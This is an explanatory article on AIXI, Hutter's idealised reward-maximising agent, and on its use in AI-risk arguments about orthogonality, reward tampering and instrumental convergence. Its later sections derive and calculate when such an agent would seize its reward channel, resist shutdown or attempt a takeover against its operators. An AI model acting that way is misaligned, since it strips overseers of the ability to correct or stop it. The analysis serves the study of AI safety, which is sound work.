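# AIXI as a model of superintelligence in arguments about AI risk

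## What AIXI is and how it chooses actions

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that learns about an unknown world from experience and acts to collect as much reward as possible. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed it in 2000. The name joins "AI" to the Greek letter ξ (xi), Hutter's symbol for the probability distribution the agent is based on. The definition fits on one line, but no computer can evaluate it exactly, so nobody can build the agent.

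Researchers use AIXI as a theoretical upper limit of intelligence and as a model for reasoning about what a superintelligence would do. A superintelligence is a system far more capable than humans across virtually all cognitive tasks. LessWrong, a web forum, describes AIXI as the "perfect rolling sphere" of the theory of advanced agents. Physics students work out how a perfect sphere rolls before they study real wheels. Similarly, someone who thinks that a superintelligent machine would grab power or tamper with its own reward can first test the idea on AIXI, whose choices are all exactly defined. A critic can then point to the assumption that fails for real machines.

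### Where it came from

In 1964 the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff published a theory of prediction. His method starts with every computer program that could have produced the data so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and uses their outputs to predict what comes next. The predictions have no effect on the data that follow.

In April 2000, Hutter's paper *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* combined this theory with sequential decision theory, the mathematics of choosing a series of actions under uncertainty. The paper calls the agent AIξ and reward "credit", and it already names uncomputability as the model's major drawback. Hutter's book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* followed in 2005. Shane Legg, a doctoral student of Hutter's who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, built a general measure of machine intelligence on the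 same foundations in the 2008 thesis *Machine Super Intelligence*. A 2024 textbook by Hutter, David Quarel and Elliot Catt covers universal AI, the field that grew from these ideas. Hutter and Legg are also co-authors of *From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 Google DeepMind report with a chapter on AIXI.

### The loop of actions and percepts

The model divides time into numbered cycles. In each cycle, the agent outputs an action and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a number called the reward. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) gives limb movement as an example of an action and a camera image as an example of an observation. Reward can be very sparse. A chess-playing agent might receive +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 in every other cycle.

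The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history, and AIXI is one particular policy. The environment is everything outside the agent, and the theory models it as a program that takes in actions and returns percepts.

Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, models the agent and its environment as two Turing machines. A Turing machine is Alan Turing's abstract model of a computer, a device that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Two tapes connect the machines. One carries the agent's actions to the environment, and the other carries percepts back. Each machine also has a private work tape that the other cannot read or change. The two machines have symmetrical roles except that the environment gives the agent rewards. Hutter justifies this asymmetry on the grounds that humans will eventually be part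 of the environment and want to dictate to the agent what is good and what is wrong.

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which systems learn from reward, usually makes further assumptions about the environment, such as that its rules stay constant over time or that its next response depends only on its present state. AIXI doesn't need these assumptions. The environment may change its rules, respond to events from a million cycles ago, or contain other intelligent beings, provided that some program could generate its behaviour.

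### The universal prior

AIXI starts without knowing which program it faces, so it needs a starting probability for each one. The universal prior supplies these by giving a program that is $\ell$ bits long the weight $2^{-\ell}$. Each additional bit halves the weight, so a 3-bit program has weight 1/8 and a 4-bit program has weight 1/16.

The rule can be pictured as feeding bits from a fair coin to a universal Turing machine, which can run any program. The chance that the first three tosses spell out a given 3-bit program is 1/8, and any given longer program is less likely to turn up. The weights add up to at most 1 because the theory counts only a set of programs in which none is the beginning of another.

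Hutter traces the rule to Epicurus and William of Ockham. Epicurus taught that we should keep every hypothesis that fits the evidence, so every program starts with some weight. Ockham's razor favours the simplest hypothesis, so shorter programs start with more weight. "Simple" here describes the rules of a world, so a universe full of noise and detail can still have a fairly short program if its physical laws are compact.

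An agent's hypothesis class is the set of environments to which it assigns nonzero probability, and AIXI's class includes all computable environments. Random environments need no separate treatment, because each is equivalent to a mixture of deterministic ones. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) says theorists regard AIXI as a gold standard for a single agent because its hypothesis class is so broad.

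The length of a program depends on an arbitrary choice of universal machine, which determines the language the program is written in. Theorists often treat this choice as irrelevant because any universal machine can imitate any other using an interpreter of fixed size. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) warn in *From AGI to ASI* that the choice may matter in practice. An interpreter of only 100 bits can change a program's weight by a factor of $2^{100}$, which supports their warning.

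### Learning by elimination

As the history grows, AIXI revises its probabilities by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence. If a deterministic program, given the actions the agent has taken, outputs even one percept that differs from what the agent received, its probability drops to zero. The remaining programs keep the same probabilities relative to one another.

Suppose the observations are the successive digits of π. After the first few digits, the short program that calculates π has most of the remaining probability, and the agent confidently predicts the next digit. Other programs also fit the digits seen so far, such as one that prints a thousand digits of π and then switches to zeros. No finite history can rule out all of these programs, but they are longer and so carry less weight.

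### Planning

AIXI uses its predictions to choose an action by searching a tree of possible futures. The tree branches from the present into each action the agent could take, then into every percept that could follow, then into every next action, and so on to the end of the agent's life. The search computes values from the end of the tree backwards, averaging over percepts according to their probability and taking the best action wherever the agent has a choice. Computer scientists call this procedure expectimax.

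The alternation has to follow the order of events, because the agent sees each percept before it chooses its next action. A plan made this way has actions that depend on earlier percepts, such as trying the window if the door turns out to be locked.

AIXI's choices depend heavily on how far ahead it searches. In Hutter's 2003 example, the environment is a series of chess games and the only reward comes from winning one. An agent that maximised just the next reward would play terribly, even if it received small rewards for capturing pieces. To win, it must look beyond the length of a typical game. The simplest version of AIXI has a fixed lifetime and plans through all of it. Other versions have no last cycle and discount later rewards, giving them smaller and smaller weights so that the total stays finite. Somebody has to choose the lifetime or the discount, and Genewein and colleagues note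 that no choice is uniquely right for tasks without a fixed end.

### The equation

Here is the one-line definition that Hutter gave in 2012, for the version with a fixed lifetime:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1..a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

It is easiest to read from the right.

- $q$ is a program that might be the environment, $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits, and $2^{-\ell(q)}$ is its weight in the universal prior.
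- $U$ is the universal Turing machine that runs $q$. The condition under the last sum admits only those programs that, when they receive the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$, output the observations and rewards $o_1r_1$ to $o_mr_m$. The percepts before cycle $k$ have already happened, so this condition does the work of learning. Those from $k$ onwards belong to one possible future.
- $k$ is the present cycle and $m$ is the last cycle of the agent's life. The bracket $[r_k+\cdots+r_m]$ is the total reward still to come in that future.
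- Each $\sum_{o\,r}$ adds up the results over all possible percepts in one cycle. Together with the program weights, this produces the average.
- Each $\max_a$ selects the best action in a later cycle. The $\arg\max$ at the front returns the best present action itself, where a plain $\max$ would return its value.

The weights in the formula do not add up to 1 once the agent has eliminated some programs. Dividing them by their sum would turn them into proper probabilities, but it would also divide every action's score by the same number, so the same action would still score highest.

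### A worked example

Suppose the agent has one cycle left and a choice between actions A and B. Only two programs still fit the history, one 3 bits long and one 5 bits long. (Real programs would be far longer, and infinitely many would fit.) The two programs have weights of 1/8 and 1/32. Dividing each weight by their sum, 5/32, gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2.

| Action | Reward if the 3-bit program is true (0.8) | Reward if the 5-bit program is true (0.2) | Expected reward |
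|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.4 | 1 | 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.52 |

AIXI takes B because B's large reward under the less likely program outweighs the small loss from not taking A under the program that is four times as likely.

If the longer program is instead 6 bits long, the probabilities become 8/9 and 1/9, the expected reward of B falls to about 0.467, and AIXI takes A when one cycle is left. With two cycles and the same payoffs in each, B is again the better first action. Both programs predict a reward of 0.5 for A, so taking A doesn't show which program is true. The best expected total after starting with A is 1.0. Starting with B yields about 0.467 on average and identifies the true program, because a reward of 0.4 rules out the 6-bit program and a reward of 1 rules out the 3-bit one. The agent can then choose the better action in the second cycle, which adds an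 expected 0.556 for a total of about 1.022.

AIXI's exploration results from its planning, without any bonus for curiosity. According to Genewein and colleagues, AIXI explores only where it expects the information to be useful, and stops once it is certain enough about its environment.

### What "uncomputable" means

A problem is computable if some program always finishes and gives the right answer, whatever the input and however long it takes. Perfect chess is computable because a program could search every possible game, although no machine will ever have time to finish. A problem is uncomputable if no such program exists, and faster hardware does not help. The standard example is Turing's halting problem, which is to determine, for any given program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever.

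AIXI has the same problem. To weigh a possible future, one must know which programs would output it. A program might reproduce the first hundred percepts correctly and then stall. It could produce the next percept in a minute, in a billion years or never, and no general method can determine which. A computer could run all programs side by side and add each one's weight to the total when the right output appears. The total would approach the true value from below, but nobody could tell how far off it still was.

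There are degrees of uncomputability. Hutter wrote in 2012 that AIXI is "limit-computable", which means that some program could give an endless series of provisional answers that eventually settles on the right one, with no signal that it has done so. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved that this is false for the version with an unlimited future, as Hutter's book defines it, for two reasons. First, if two actions have exactly equal value, either would be a correct choice, but the estimates of their values can keep changing which one ranks higher, so the provisional answer may never settle. Second, the book's formula for value counts only those futures in which the environment keeps responding forever, which no finite computation can confirm.

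Leike and Hutter showed that an agent can avoid both obstacles and be limit-computable if it accepts any action within a small margin of the best and calculates value cycle by cycle, so that it need not assume an endless future. Their bounds do not settle whether Hutter's description was right for the exact agent with a fixed lifetime, which is the one in the equation above. These results do not provide a usable algorithm. Working programs inspired by AIXI replace the class of all computable environments with a much smaller one. Hutter reports that one of these programs learned noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and Pac-Man by trial and error, without being given the rules.

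### The features on which the risk arguments turn

AIXI's only goal is reward. The equation has no term for human welfare, the agent's own survival, or what people intended when they set up the reward. These affect its choices only through the sum $r_k+\cdots+r_m$.

The rewards in that sum are numbers AIXI receives as part of its percept, along with the camera image. A high number counts the same whatever caused it. Hutter saw that this raises awkward questions about a robot with an AIXI brain. The 2012 article lists several, including whether the robot would hack its own reward system and whether it would manipulate or threaten its teacher to get more reward.

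Because AIXI plans far ahead, it can value actions that bring no immediate reward. It can prefer an action that improves its control over the next million cycles to one that brings a modest reward at once, and arguments about power-seeking are based on this preference.

AIXI is uncomputable, unlike any machine that people could build. This also limits what it can represent, because its hypothesis class contains only computable environments. A world containing AIXI would include an uncomputable process and so fall outside that class. AIXI therefore cannot represent itself, or a second AIXI, as part of its environment.

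Finally, AIXI is separate from its environment and interacts with it only through actions and percepts, so researchers call it a dualist agent. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, report that AIXI is commonly compared to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons and does not suppose that the game is simulating the player. Within the model, nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite the agent's policy. A real computer lacks this protection because its calculations take place in the same physical world that its actions change. Critics have asked whether an agent built on AIXI's dualist assumption would destroy its own hardware by mistake.

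## What an uncomputable ideal can show about real machines

Real machines have finite time and memory, and no finite amount is enough to run AIXI. An argument that uses AIXI to warn about real machines therefore has to show why its conclusion applies to them. How hard this is depends on how the argument uses AIXI. Researchers have used it as an upper limit on intelligence, as proof that a highly capable agent could have almost any goal, and as a test case for safety proposals.

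### The case against reasoning from AIXI

The fact that nobody can build AIXI is only a weak objection to using it as a model, since physicists use perfect spheres as models and nobody can build those either. A more serious objection is that, even if idealisation is acceptable in general, it is unclear what connects this ideal to any particular machine.

A machine could at best approximate AIXI, and the known guarantees are for computation that runs forever. Leike and Hutter hold that an ideal of a perfect agent should at least be limit-computable, meaning that some program's provisional answers eventually settle on the right one. Their near-optimal version of AIXI meets this condition. But they also proved that finding a near-optimal policy is undecidable, so no algorithm can take a margin of error and reliably return, in finite time, a policy within that margin.

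There are also many finite versions of AIXI, and they need not agree. Hutter's AIXItl considers only programs below a certain length and running time, while another version gives less weight to slow programs. The philosopher Sven Neth describes a related difficulty with Solomonoff's theory of prediction in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022). Critics often object that the theory's starting probabilities depend on the choice of universal machine and that nobody can compute them. Defenders answer the first objection by noting that the different starting probabilities converge as data accumulate, and the second by pointing to computable approximations. Neth argues that these answers conflict, because the computable approximations do not always converge.

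A machine that collects almost as much reward as AIXI could still behave quite differently. Suppose seizing control of the reward signal yields an expected total of 100 points and doing the assigned work yields 99. AIXI would seize the signal, but an agent guaranteed only to come within 2 points of the best possible total might do either. If the work yielded only 60 points, every agent with that guarantee would seize the signal. So a theorem about what AIXI does applies to a near-optimal agent only if the alternatives are worse by more than the agent's margin of error. Applying the theorem to an actual machine also requires proving or measuring how large that machine's error is, which nobody has done for today's AI systems.

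### AIXI as an upper limit

There are two ways to reduce uncertainty about superintelligence, according to Genewein and colleagues. Forecasters can work from below by extrapolating from present systems, at the risk that a superintelligence turns out very different. Theorists can work from above by studying the limit that no system can pass. For a scale, the report uses the measure of intelligence that Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007:

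$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $\pi$ is a policy, $\mu$ ranges over all computable environments, $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for $\mu$, and $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the policy's expected total reward in that environment. The score is an average over all computable environments, with more weight on simple ones.

AIXI has the highest possible score by definition. Human-level AI and superintelligence lie lower on the same scale. To illustrate where superintelligence begins, Genewein and colleagues imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts spending ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology. A superintelligence would reliably outperform such a group in perhaps a tenth of the time.

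If every physical process is computable, a widely accepted conjecture that the physicist Roger Penrose has questioned, then our world is one of the environments in the average. No agent, and therefore no machine, can have a higher average than AIXI. A similar limit applies to learning. Solomonoff's method makes the fewest prediction errors averaged over all computable environments, so no machine can learn from less data on that average. This reasoning holds even though AIXI cannot exist, because an upper limit doesn't have to be reachable.

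The ceiling, though, applies only to average performance. In the worked example, AIXI chooses action B, but if the 3-bit program were true, an agent that always took A would do better. Genewein and colleagues accept that a large neural network could beat AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks. AIXI is guaranteed to win only when the set of tasks is broad enough and the comparison is fair. AIXI starts with no experience, whereas a finished language model has already learned from a vast amount of text, so a fair comparison would give AIXI the same data first.

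The report lists other shortcomings. Averaging over all computable worlds may be the wrong way to measure systems that have to be useful in this one, but narrowing the set would require strong assumptions about which worlds matter. Theorists have had limited success turning the theory into practical algorithms, and it has not been the main driver of modern AI. The ranking of agents also depends so strongly on the choice of universal machine that Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, call the Legg–Hutter measure entirely subjective.

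Genewein and colleagues compare the theory to thermodynamics, which does not immediately provide a recipe for a modern combustion engine. This is a good comparison for defending the study of upper limits. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot worked out the greatest efficiency any heat engine can have between two temperatures. Between 600 and 300 kelvin, it is 50%. No real engine reaches the limit, but engineers can measure how far theirs falls short. Nobody can do the same for an AI system, because AIXI's score is uncomputable. Carnot's formula also does not predict how a boiler will explode. Similarly, a limit on performance does not show how a machine would behave and go wrong, which is what arguments about AI risk are mostly about.

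AIXI also doesn't show how close real machines can get to it. The known algorithms that approach AIXI by brute force need very rapid growth in computing power to improve steadily. Physical limits such as the speed of light also apply, and some experiments take a long time however clever the experimenter is. Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off near human ability, but they base this partly on the practical advantages of digital machines, such as speed and exact copying. AIXI's position far above humans on the scale would not be enough to support that conclusion.

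### AIXI as an existence proof

The orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom formulated in 2012, holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. This contradicts many people's expectation that a sufficiently intelligent machine would also be moral.

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, used AIXI to defend a narrower version of the orthogonality thesis. He conceded that the thesis is false if taken literally. An agent whose goal is to become much less efficient will not stay intelligent for long, and a goal that takes five planets' worth of material to write down would cripple any agent that had it. Setting such cases aside, he claimed that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, where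 "intelligence" means effectiveness at achieving goals in many kinds of situation.

The argument has five steps:

1. A designer can pair any measurable goal with a reward signal that pays the agent for bringing about the states of the world that the goal calls for.
2. AIXI is the most effective of all reward maximisers, and it works with whatever reward signal the designer plugs in.
3. So, in theory, a supremely capable agent exists for any such goal.
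4. Imagine that an AIXI-like agent has one of these goals, and that its task is to design an AI that could exist in our universe and would achieve the goal there. It would use its vast intelligence to design the most effective one possible.
5. That AI would be a highly intelligent agent with the chosen goal, and it could exist even though its designer could not.

The first three steps don't require a machine that anyone could build, because they are a reply to a claim about intelligence in general. Armstrong cites an argument, based on the work of the philosopher Alan Gewirth, that every agent must respect the freedom and well-being of all other agents. A single counterexample, even a purely mathematical one, is enough to refute a claim about every agent. AIXI is such a counterexample, because nothing in its equation allows a moral argument to change what the agent maximises.

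The argument is weaker when it moves to physical agents. If the laws of physics allowed no effective agent with a certain goal, the AIXI-like designer would fail just as a human designer would. Assuming that it succeeds therefore assumes most of what the argument is supposed to establish. Armstrong states the claim conditionally, saying that the AI can exist if the designer can succeed in the thought experiment.

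Armstrong then argues that anyone who denies the thesis must believe there is some goal that no real-world agent could pursue effectively. It would follow that a strongly motivated human society with huge resources and a million years would fail to design such an agent, and that no course of evolution or reinforcement learning could ever produce one. It would even follow that a rich and determined human society could not effectively pursue the goal itself, which Armstrong finds contrary to everything we know about human nature. This argument is the most persuasive part of the case, and it does not use AIXI.

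None of this makes a bad goal likely. Armstrong says that the results make the thesis more likely to be true of agents people could build but do not prove it, and that the thesis is mainly a warning to AI designers that high intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals. AIXI has no bearing on how often a particular method of building AI would produce bad goals.

### AIXI as a test case

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the safety of smarter-than-human AI, chose its research problems by asking what people would still be unable to solve if the challenge were much easier. One way to make a problem easier is to imagine unlimited computing power. The article *unbounded analysis* describes this method, in which researchers work out how a program would behave even though no physical computer could run it.

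Chess is the standard precedent. In 1836 the writer Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play it, because chess moves, unlike the steps of an arithmetical calculation, do not follow necessarily from one another. In 1950 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed how a program could play perfectly by searching every possible sequence of moves. A practical program took much longer, and Deep Blue did not beat the world champion until 1997. But Shannon had identified the work to be done, and Poe could not have begun to write a practical program without the idea of a search tree.

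In AI safety, MIRI used the method to find out which problems people could not solve even by brute force. Suppose a sealed box displays a picture and some questions about it, accepts answers and returns a score. A program with enough computing power could get very good at answering by doing roughly what AIXI does, but considering only programs up to some length as hypotheses about the box.

The box has to be indestructible because the agent uses each hypothesis only to predict the score, regardless of how the score is produced. If an exhaustive search finds a way to open the box and make it always give the highest score, the agent will very likely do that instead of answering questions.

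Next, MIRI imagined a computer the size of Jupiter, programmed to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. This is harder than the box because no score comes in from outside. The program would have to find the carbon atoms in its own model of the world and keep track of them even after it discovered that atoms consist of smaller particles. AIXI's hypotheses are opaque programs with no labelled carbon atoms. MIRI reported that nobody knew how to write the diamond program for a computer of any size.

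The example exposes a weakness in the first step of Armstrong's argument. If a designer uses a reward signal to give an agent the goal of making diamond, the agent will maximise the signal, and it might do so by tampering with whatever measures the diamond. AIXI therefore shows only that a highly competent agent can maximise any reward signal, not that it can pursue any goal. Armstrong sets problems of measurement aside. The weakness doesn't refute the thesis itself, since people can want diamonds without wanting a high reading on the instrument that measures them.

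*Unbounded analysis* calls Hutter's proposal of AIXI a watershed in alignment theory because it was completely specified. When someone pointed out that the agent would try to seize its reward channel, nobody could reply "Oh, I didn't mean that." When a critic finds a fault in a vaguer design, the designer can add a safeguard that the original description left out.

Because nobody can run the code, this method can miss some mistakes that a failed program would have revealed. A researcher can also simplify away the hard part of the problem. *Unbounded analysis* gives the example of an agent that wants to build a successor with the same goals. The problem looks easy if the agent can simulate its successor exactly, but then the agent must be larger than the successor. The solution is therefore no use to an agent that wants to build something smarter than itself. Another mistake is to hide the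 difficulty in an undefined term. Someone worried that an agent will damage its own hardware might add "the value of all effects on the agent's hardware" to the formula without saying how to calculate it.

MIRI answers the objection that AIXI cannot exist by saying that nobody intends to run it. Deep Blue did not search every possible game, but its designers needed the idea of a search tree. This is a fair defence of AIXI as a source of concepts, though it doesn't make every result about AIXI a prediction. A safety proposal that fails for AIXI does not work for reward maximisers in general. It may still work for a weaker machine that never finds the plan for opening the box, but then people's safety depends partly on the machine's weakness, and its designers should expect trouble as they make it more capable.

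### Which results could carry over

A safety proposal that works for AIXI might fail on a real machine, because the machine might lack whatever property made the proposal work. In *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, Wyeth accepts much of this objection. In the discussion of the post, Wyeth says that statements about AIXI will hold for real systems only asymptotically at best, that is, in the limit. To carry over, a safety guarantee therefore has to hold even when some quantity in the real machine is off by a constant factor, for example ten times too large or too small.

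Suppose a design makes AIXI ask a human before any action that it estimates has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster. A real machine's estimates might be ten times too low. The designers can allow for that by setting its threshold at 1 in 10,000, though it will then ask more questions. Now suppose the design instead relies on a formula that weighs human welfare against other goods. If the machine gives welfare a tenth of its proper weight, it may aim for a different future altogether, and the designers can't correct the error with a cautious setting unless they know whether the weight is too high or too low. Wyeth thinks constant factors would probably be enough to spoil attempts to give a machine the right values, so the AIXI framework leads Wyeth to think less about alignment and more about control. Wyeth has the most confidence in a system that does limited damage while it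 repeatedly asks people to clarify its goals.

*Unbounded analysis* uses chess to argue that real systems might approach AIXI. Early chess programs had odd habits that came from their particular algorithms, whereas modern ones seem to human observers simply to make good moves. As agents improve, then, how they are built may affect their behavior less. But chess has fixed rules and an unambiguous winner, so strong programs are all improving at the same thing. It's much less clear that AI systems in the wider world are all improving at one thing.

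AIXI Labs, a safety organisation that Wyeth helps to run, goes further. Its founders believe that agents that keep learning from reward over long periods converge towards some version of AIXI as they become more powerful, though they say this claim needs more rigour and are unsure how closely such agents would converge or by what path. A commenter on their announcement found it plausible that theorists can define a sequence of agents that converges to something like AIXI, but saw little reason to believe that the systems companies actually train form such a sequence. The commenter is right that the first claim, which is theoretical, does not support the second, which is empirical. Genewein and colleagues do see a link in pretraining, because learning to predict huge amounts of data resembles a limited form of universal prediction. But they call the arguments for pushing the present approach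 to superintelligence incomplete and inconclusive.

AIXI Labs says its founders would study efficient algorithms instead of AIXI if anyone had ones that provably worked in such general environments. Standard theories of reinforcement learning get their guarantees partly by assuming that the agent can recover from any mistake, which excludes the catastrophes that are the main concern of AI safety. Wyeth provisionally takes what AIXI Labs calls a "modest stance", which is that no simpler model than AIXI contains all the difficulties that people would face in aligning a superintelligence. This reason for studying AIXI does not depend on convergence.

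### Why one model is not enough

AIXI is one of many models in which an agent maximises expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probability. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales, who also co-wrote *From AGI to ASI*, points out that choosing exactly as such an agent would is computationally intractable if the agent represents the world in fine detail. He does not conclude that the models are useless, since a machine might approximate the ideal, either generally or only in the situations it is most likely to meet.

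A model of this kind can also be uninformative, because with enough freedom to choose the utilities, any behaviour counts as maximising something. For example, someone might pay a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot and a third to swap the carrot for the original apple. This seems irrational, but an observer can describe the person as valuing a banana now, a carrot a minute later and an apple a minute after that. Bales concludes that the models become informative only with substantive assumptions about what the agent wants.

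AIXI does include such an assumption, since its utility is the sum of its rewards, so it yields definite predictions where the general theory yields none. Many of those predictions therefore depend on the assumption about reward at least as much as on AIXI's unlimited intelligence. A critic who doubts that a real machine would pursue reward can reject them without mentioning uncomputability.

Bales recommends using several models together. These could include expected utility theory, looser accounts of goal-directed behaviour, game theory for dealings between people, institutions and machines, and models from cognitive science. Bales calls these models "small islands of evidence in a vast sea of uncertainty". For AIXI, this suggests checking whether another model supports the same conclusion. A result that also appears in a model with limited computation or a different account of goals is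 less likely to be a by-product of AIXI's peculiarities.

### A test for arguments that use AIXI

When an argument about AI risk relies on AIXI, a reader can check which premise assumes unlimited computation and whether the conclusion still follows without that assumption.

In MIRI's example of the box, the agent has unlimited computation, so it searches every plan and is certain to find one that opens the box. The conclusion also holds for any machine that searches well enough to find such a plan and chooses its plans by their predicted score. Researchers can investigate both conditions in real systems.

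An argument that a superintelligence would foresee every attempt to switch it off, because AIXI considers every possible future, depends entirely on unlimited computation. A finite machine can be far more capable than any human and still overlook things. Without the premise of unlimited computation, the argument supports only the conclusion that a superintelligence might foresee many such attempts.

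AIXI has other unrealistic features besides unlimited computation. The environment waits while AIXI calculates, and only actions and percepts can cross the boundary between them. More computing power would not remove either assumption. The argument that an AIXI-like machine would destroy its own hardware depends on the sealed boundary at least as much as on unlimited computation.

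## Why a reward maximiser would seek power and resist shutdown

Many arguments about AI risk rely on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation. For example, we can guess that a stranger would rather have more money even if we don't know what they would buy with it.

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that any sufficiently advanced AI system will have certain "drives" unless its designers explicitly counteract them. These include improving itself, protecting itself, protecting its goal from changes, and acquiring resources. Omohundro's main example in his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) is a robot that cares only about chess. It can't play chess if it is turned off, so it will try to stop people from turning it off, even if it has no fear of death. It will also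 try to copy itself onto other machines and steal resources, even if it has no liking for wealth.

In 2012, Nick Bostrom named this the instrumental convergence thesis and stated it more carefully. It holds that attaining certain instrumental goals would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* combined this with the orthogonality thesis. If a superintelligence could have almost any goal, and most goals make survival and resources useful, then giving a machine a harmless goal doesn't guarantee that it will behave harmlessly.

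### Deriving the thesis for AIXI

AIXI's goal is known, so for AIXI the thesis becomes a claim about one sum. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, the usual convention, and that the agent receives nothing after a shutdown. The value of a plan is then

$$V=\sum_{t=k}^{m}P(\text{running at }t)\times E[\,r_t\mid\text{running at }t\,]$$

where $k$ is the present cycle and $m$ the last. The first factor is the probability that the agent is still running in cycle $t$, and the second is its average reward in that cycle if it is. The argument has four steps:

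1. AIXI chooses the plan with the highest $V$.
2. If two plans pay equally well while the agent is running, and one makes shutdown less likely, that plan has the higher $V$.
3. Resources such as money, computers and energy make more plans possible. The best plan in a larger set is at least as good as the best in a smaller one.
4. People who can switch the agent off or compete with it for resources can lower $V$. AIXI will therefore take these abilities away from them whenever the expected gain exceeds the cost, including the risk of failure.

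None of the steps depends on what people reward the agent for. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) says that AIXI would arguably seek power even at its creators' expense, whatever form of reward they chose. An agent that had seized its reward signal would have a further motive to seek power, because it would need to stop people from taking the signal back.

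Only part of Omohundro's list applies to AIXI. Nothing in the environment can overwrite AIXI's policy, so it has no reason to protect its goal from changes and no way to improve itself. The derivation also does not show how often the gain in step 4 exceeds the loss.

### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are invented. An agent has 100 steps left. If it complies with its operators, it receives 0.8 a step, with a 2% chance between steps that they shut it down for good. Its expected total is

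$$0.8\times(1+0.98+0.98^2+\cdots+0.98^{99})\approx 34.7$$

If it attempts a takeover instead, it receives nothing for 10 steps. The attempt then succeeds with probability 0.7, and the agent receives a reward of 1 per step for the remaining 90 steps with no risk of shutdown. If the attempt fails, it receives nothing more. The expected total is 0.7 × 90 = 63, so AIXI would attempt the takeover.

Each row of the table changes one assumption.

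| Change | Complying | Takeover | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7 | 63.0 | Takeover |
| Horizon of 12 steps | 8.6 | 1.4 | Complying |
| Success has probability 0.3 | 34.7 | 27.0 | Complying |
| Success pays 0.5 a step | 34.7 | 31.5 | Complying |
| No risk of shutdown | 80.0 | 63.0 | Complying |
| Complying pays 1 a step | 43.4 | 63.0 | Takeover |

The takeover gives up early reward and needs time to make up for it. With the other numbers unchanged, it becomes the better plan once the horizon reaches 44 steps. In versions of AIXI with no last step, the choice depends on the discount instead of the horizon. If each step's reward counts for 10% less than the one before, complying is worth 6.8 and the takeover 2.4. If it counts for only 1% less, complying is worth 26.8 and the takeover 63.3.

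With a horizon of 100, the attempt needs about a 39% chance of success. The payoff after success could fall to 0.56 a step, well below the 0.8 for complying, and the takeover would still be slightly better. Most of the gain comes from removing the risk of shutdown. If that risk were only 0.5% a step, the two plans would be about equal.

A finite machine, unlike AIXI, might overlook the takeover plan. It might also put the chance of success at 70% when a better estimate would be 10%, and so attempt a takeover that AIXI would reject.

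### Whether bounded reward removes the motive

Limiting the reward per step does not remove the incentive to seek power, because an agent that already receives the maximum can still gain by running for longer. In the last row of the table, an agent that receives the maximum of 1 a step for complying expects a total of only 43.4, because it may not run long enough to collect more.

A limit on the total reward works better. Suppose only the first 5 points count. An agent that complies can earn them in 7 steps, and its expected total is about 4.7 after allowing for shutdown. The expected total from attempting the takeover is 0.7 × 5 = 3.5, so the agent complies. It would attempt the takeover only if the chance of success exceeded about 95%. The limit makes the agent much more cautious, but it gives little protection against an agent powerful enough to be almost certain of success. AIXI as Hutter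 defined it has no such limit.

### Whether AIXI can represent being switched off

The derivation assumed that AIXI assigns a probability to its own shutdown, although its equation has no term for shutdown. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give two ways to represent it. In the first, the environment stops sending percepts, as when a program stalls. If a hypothesis's probabilities for the possible next percepts add up to 0.98, the missing 0.02 is the chance that none arrives and the agent never acts again. In the second, the agent enters a state in which it receives the same percept, with zero reward, forever.

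Martin and colleagues proved that every policy has the same value under both descriptions, so AIXI doesn't need an explicit concept of death to avoid dying. Whether it avoids dying depends on the reward range. They also proved that a universal agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if rewards are non-negative and seeks it if all rewards are negative.

Wyeth and Hutter give an example of the trade-off between reward and survival. One action gives a reward of 1 with no risk. The other gives a reward of 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The first step's reward is weighted by one half, and each later step's weight is half the previous one. Always choosing the safe action gives an expected total of 1, while always choosing the dangerous one gives 2/3, so the safe policy is better even though its reward at each step is half as large.

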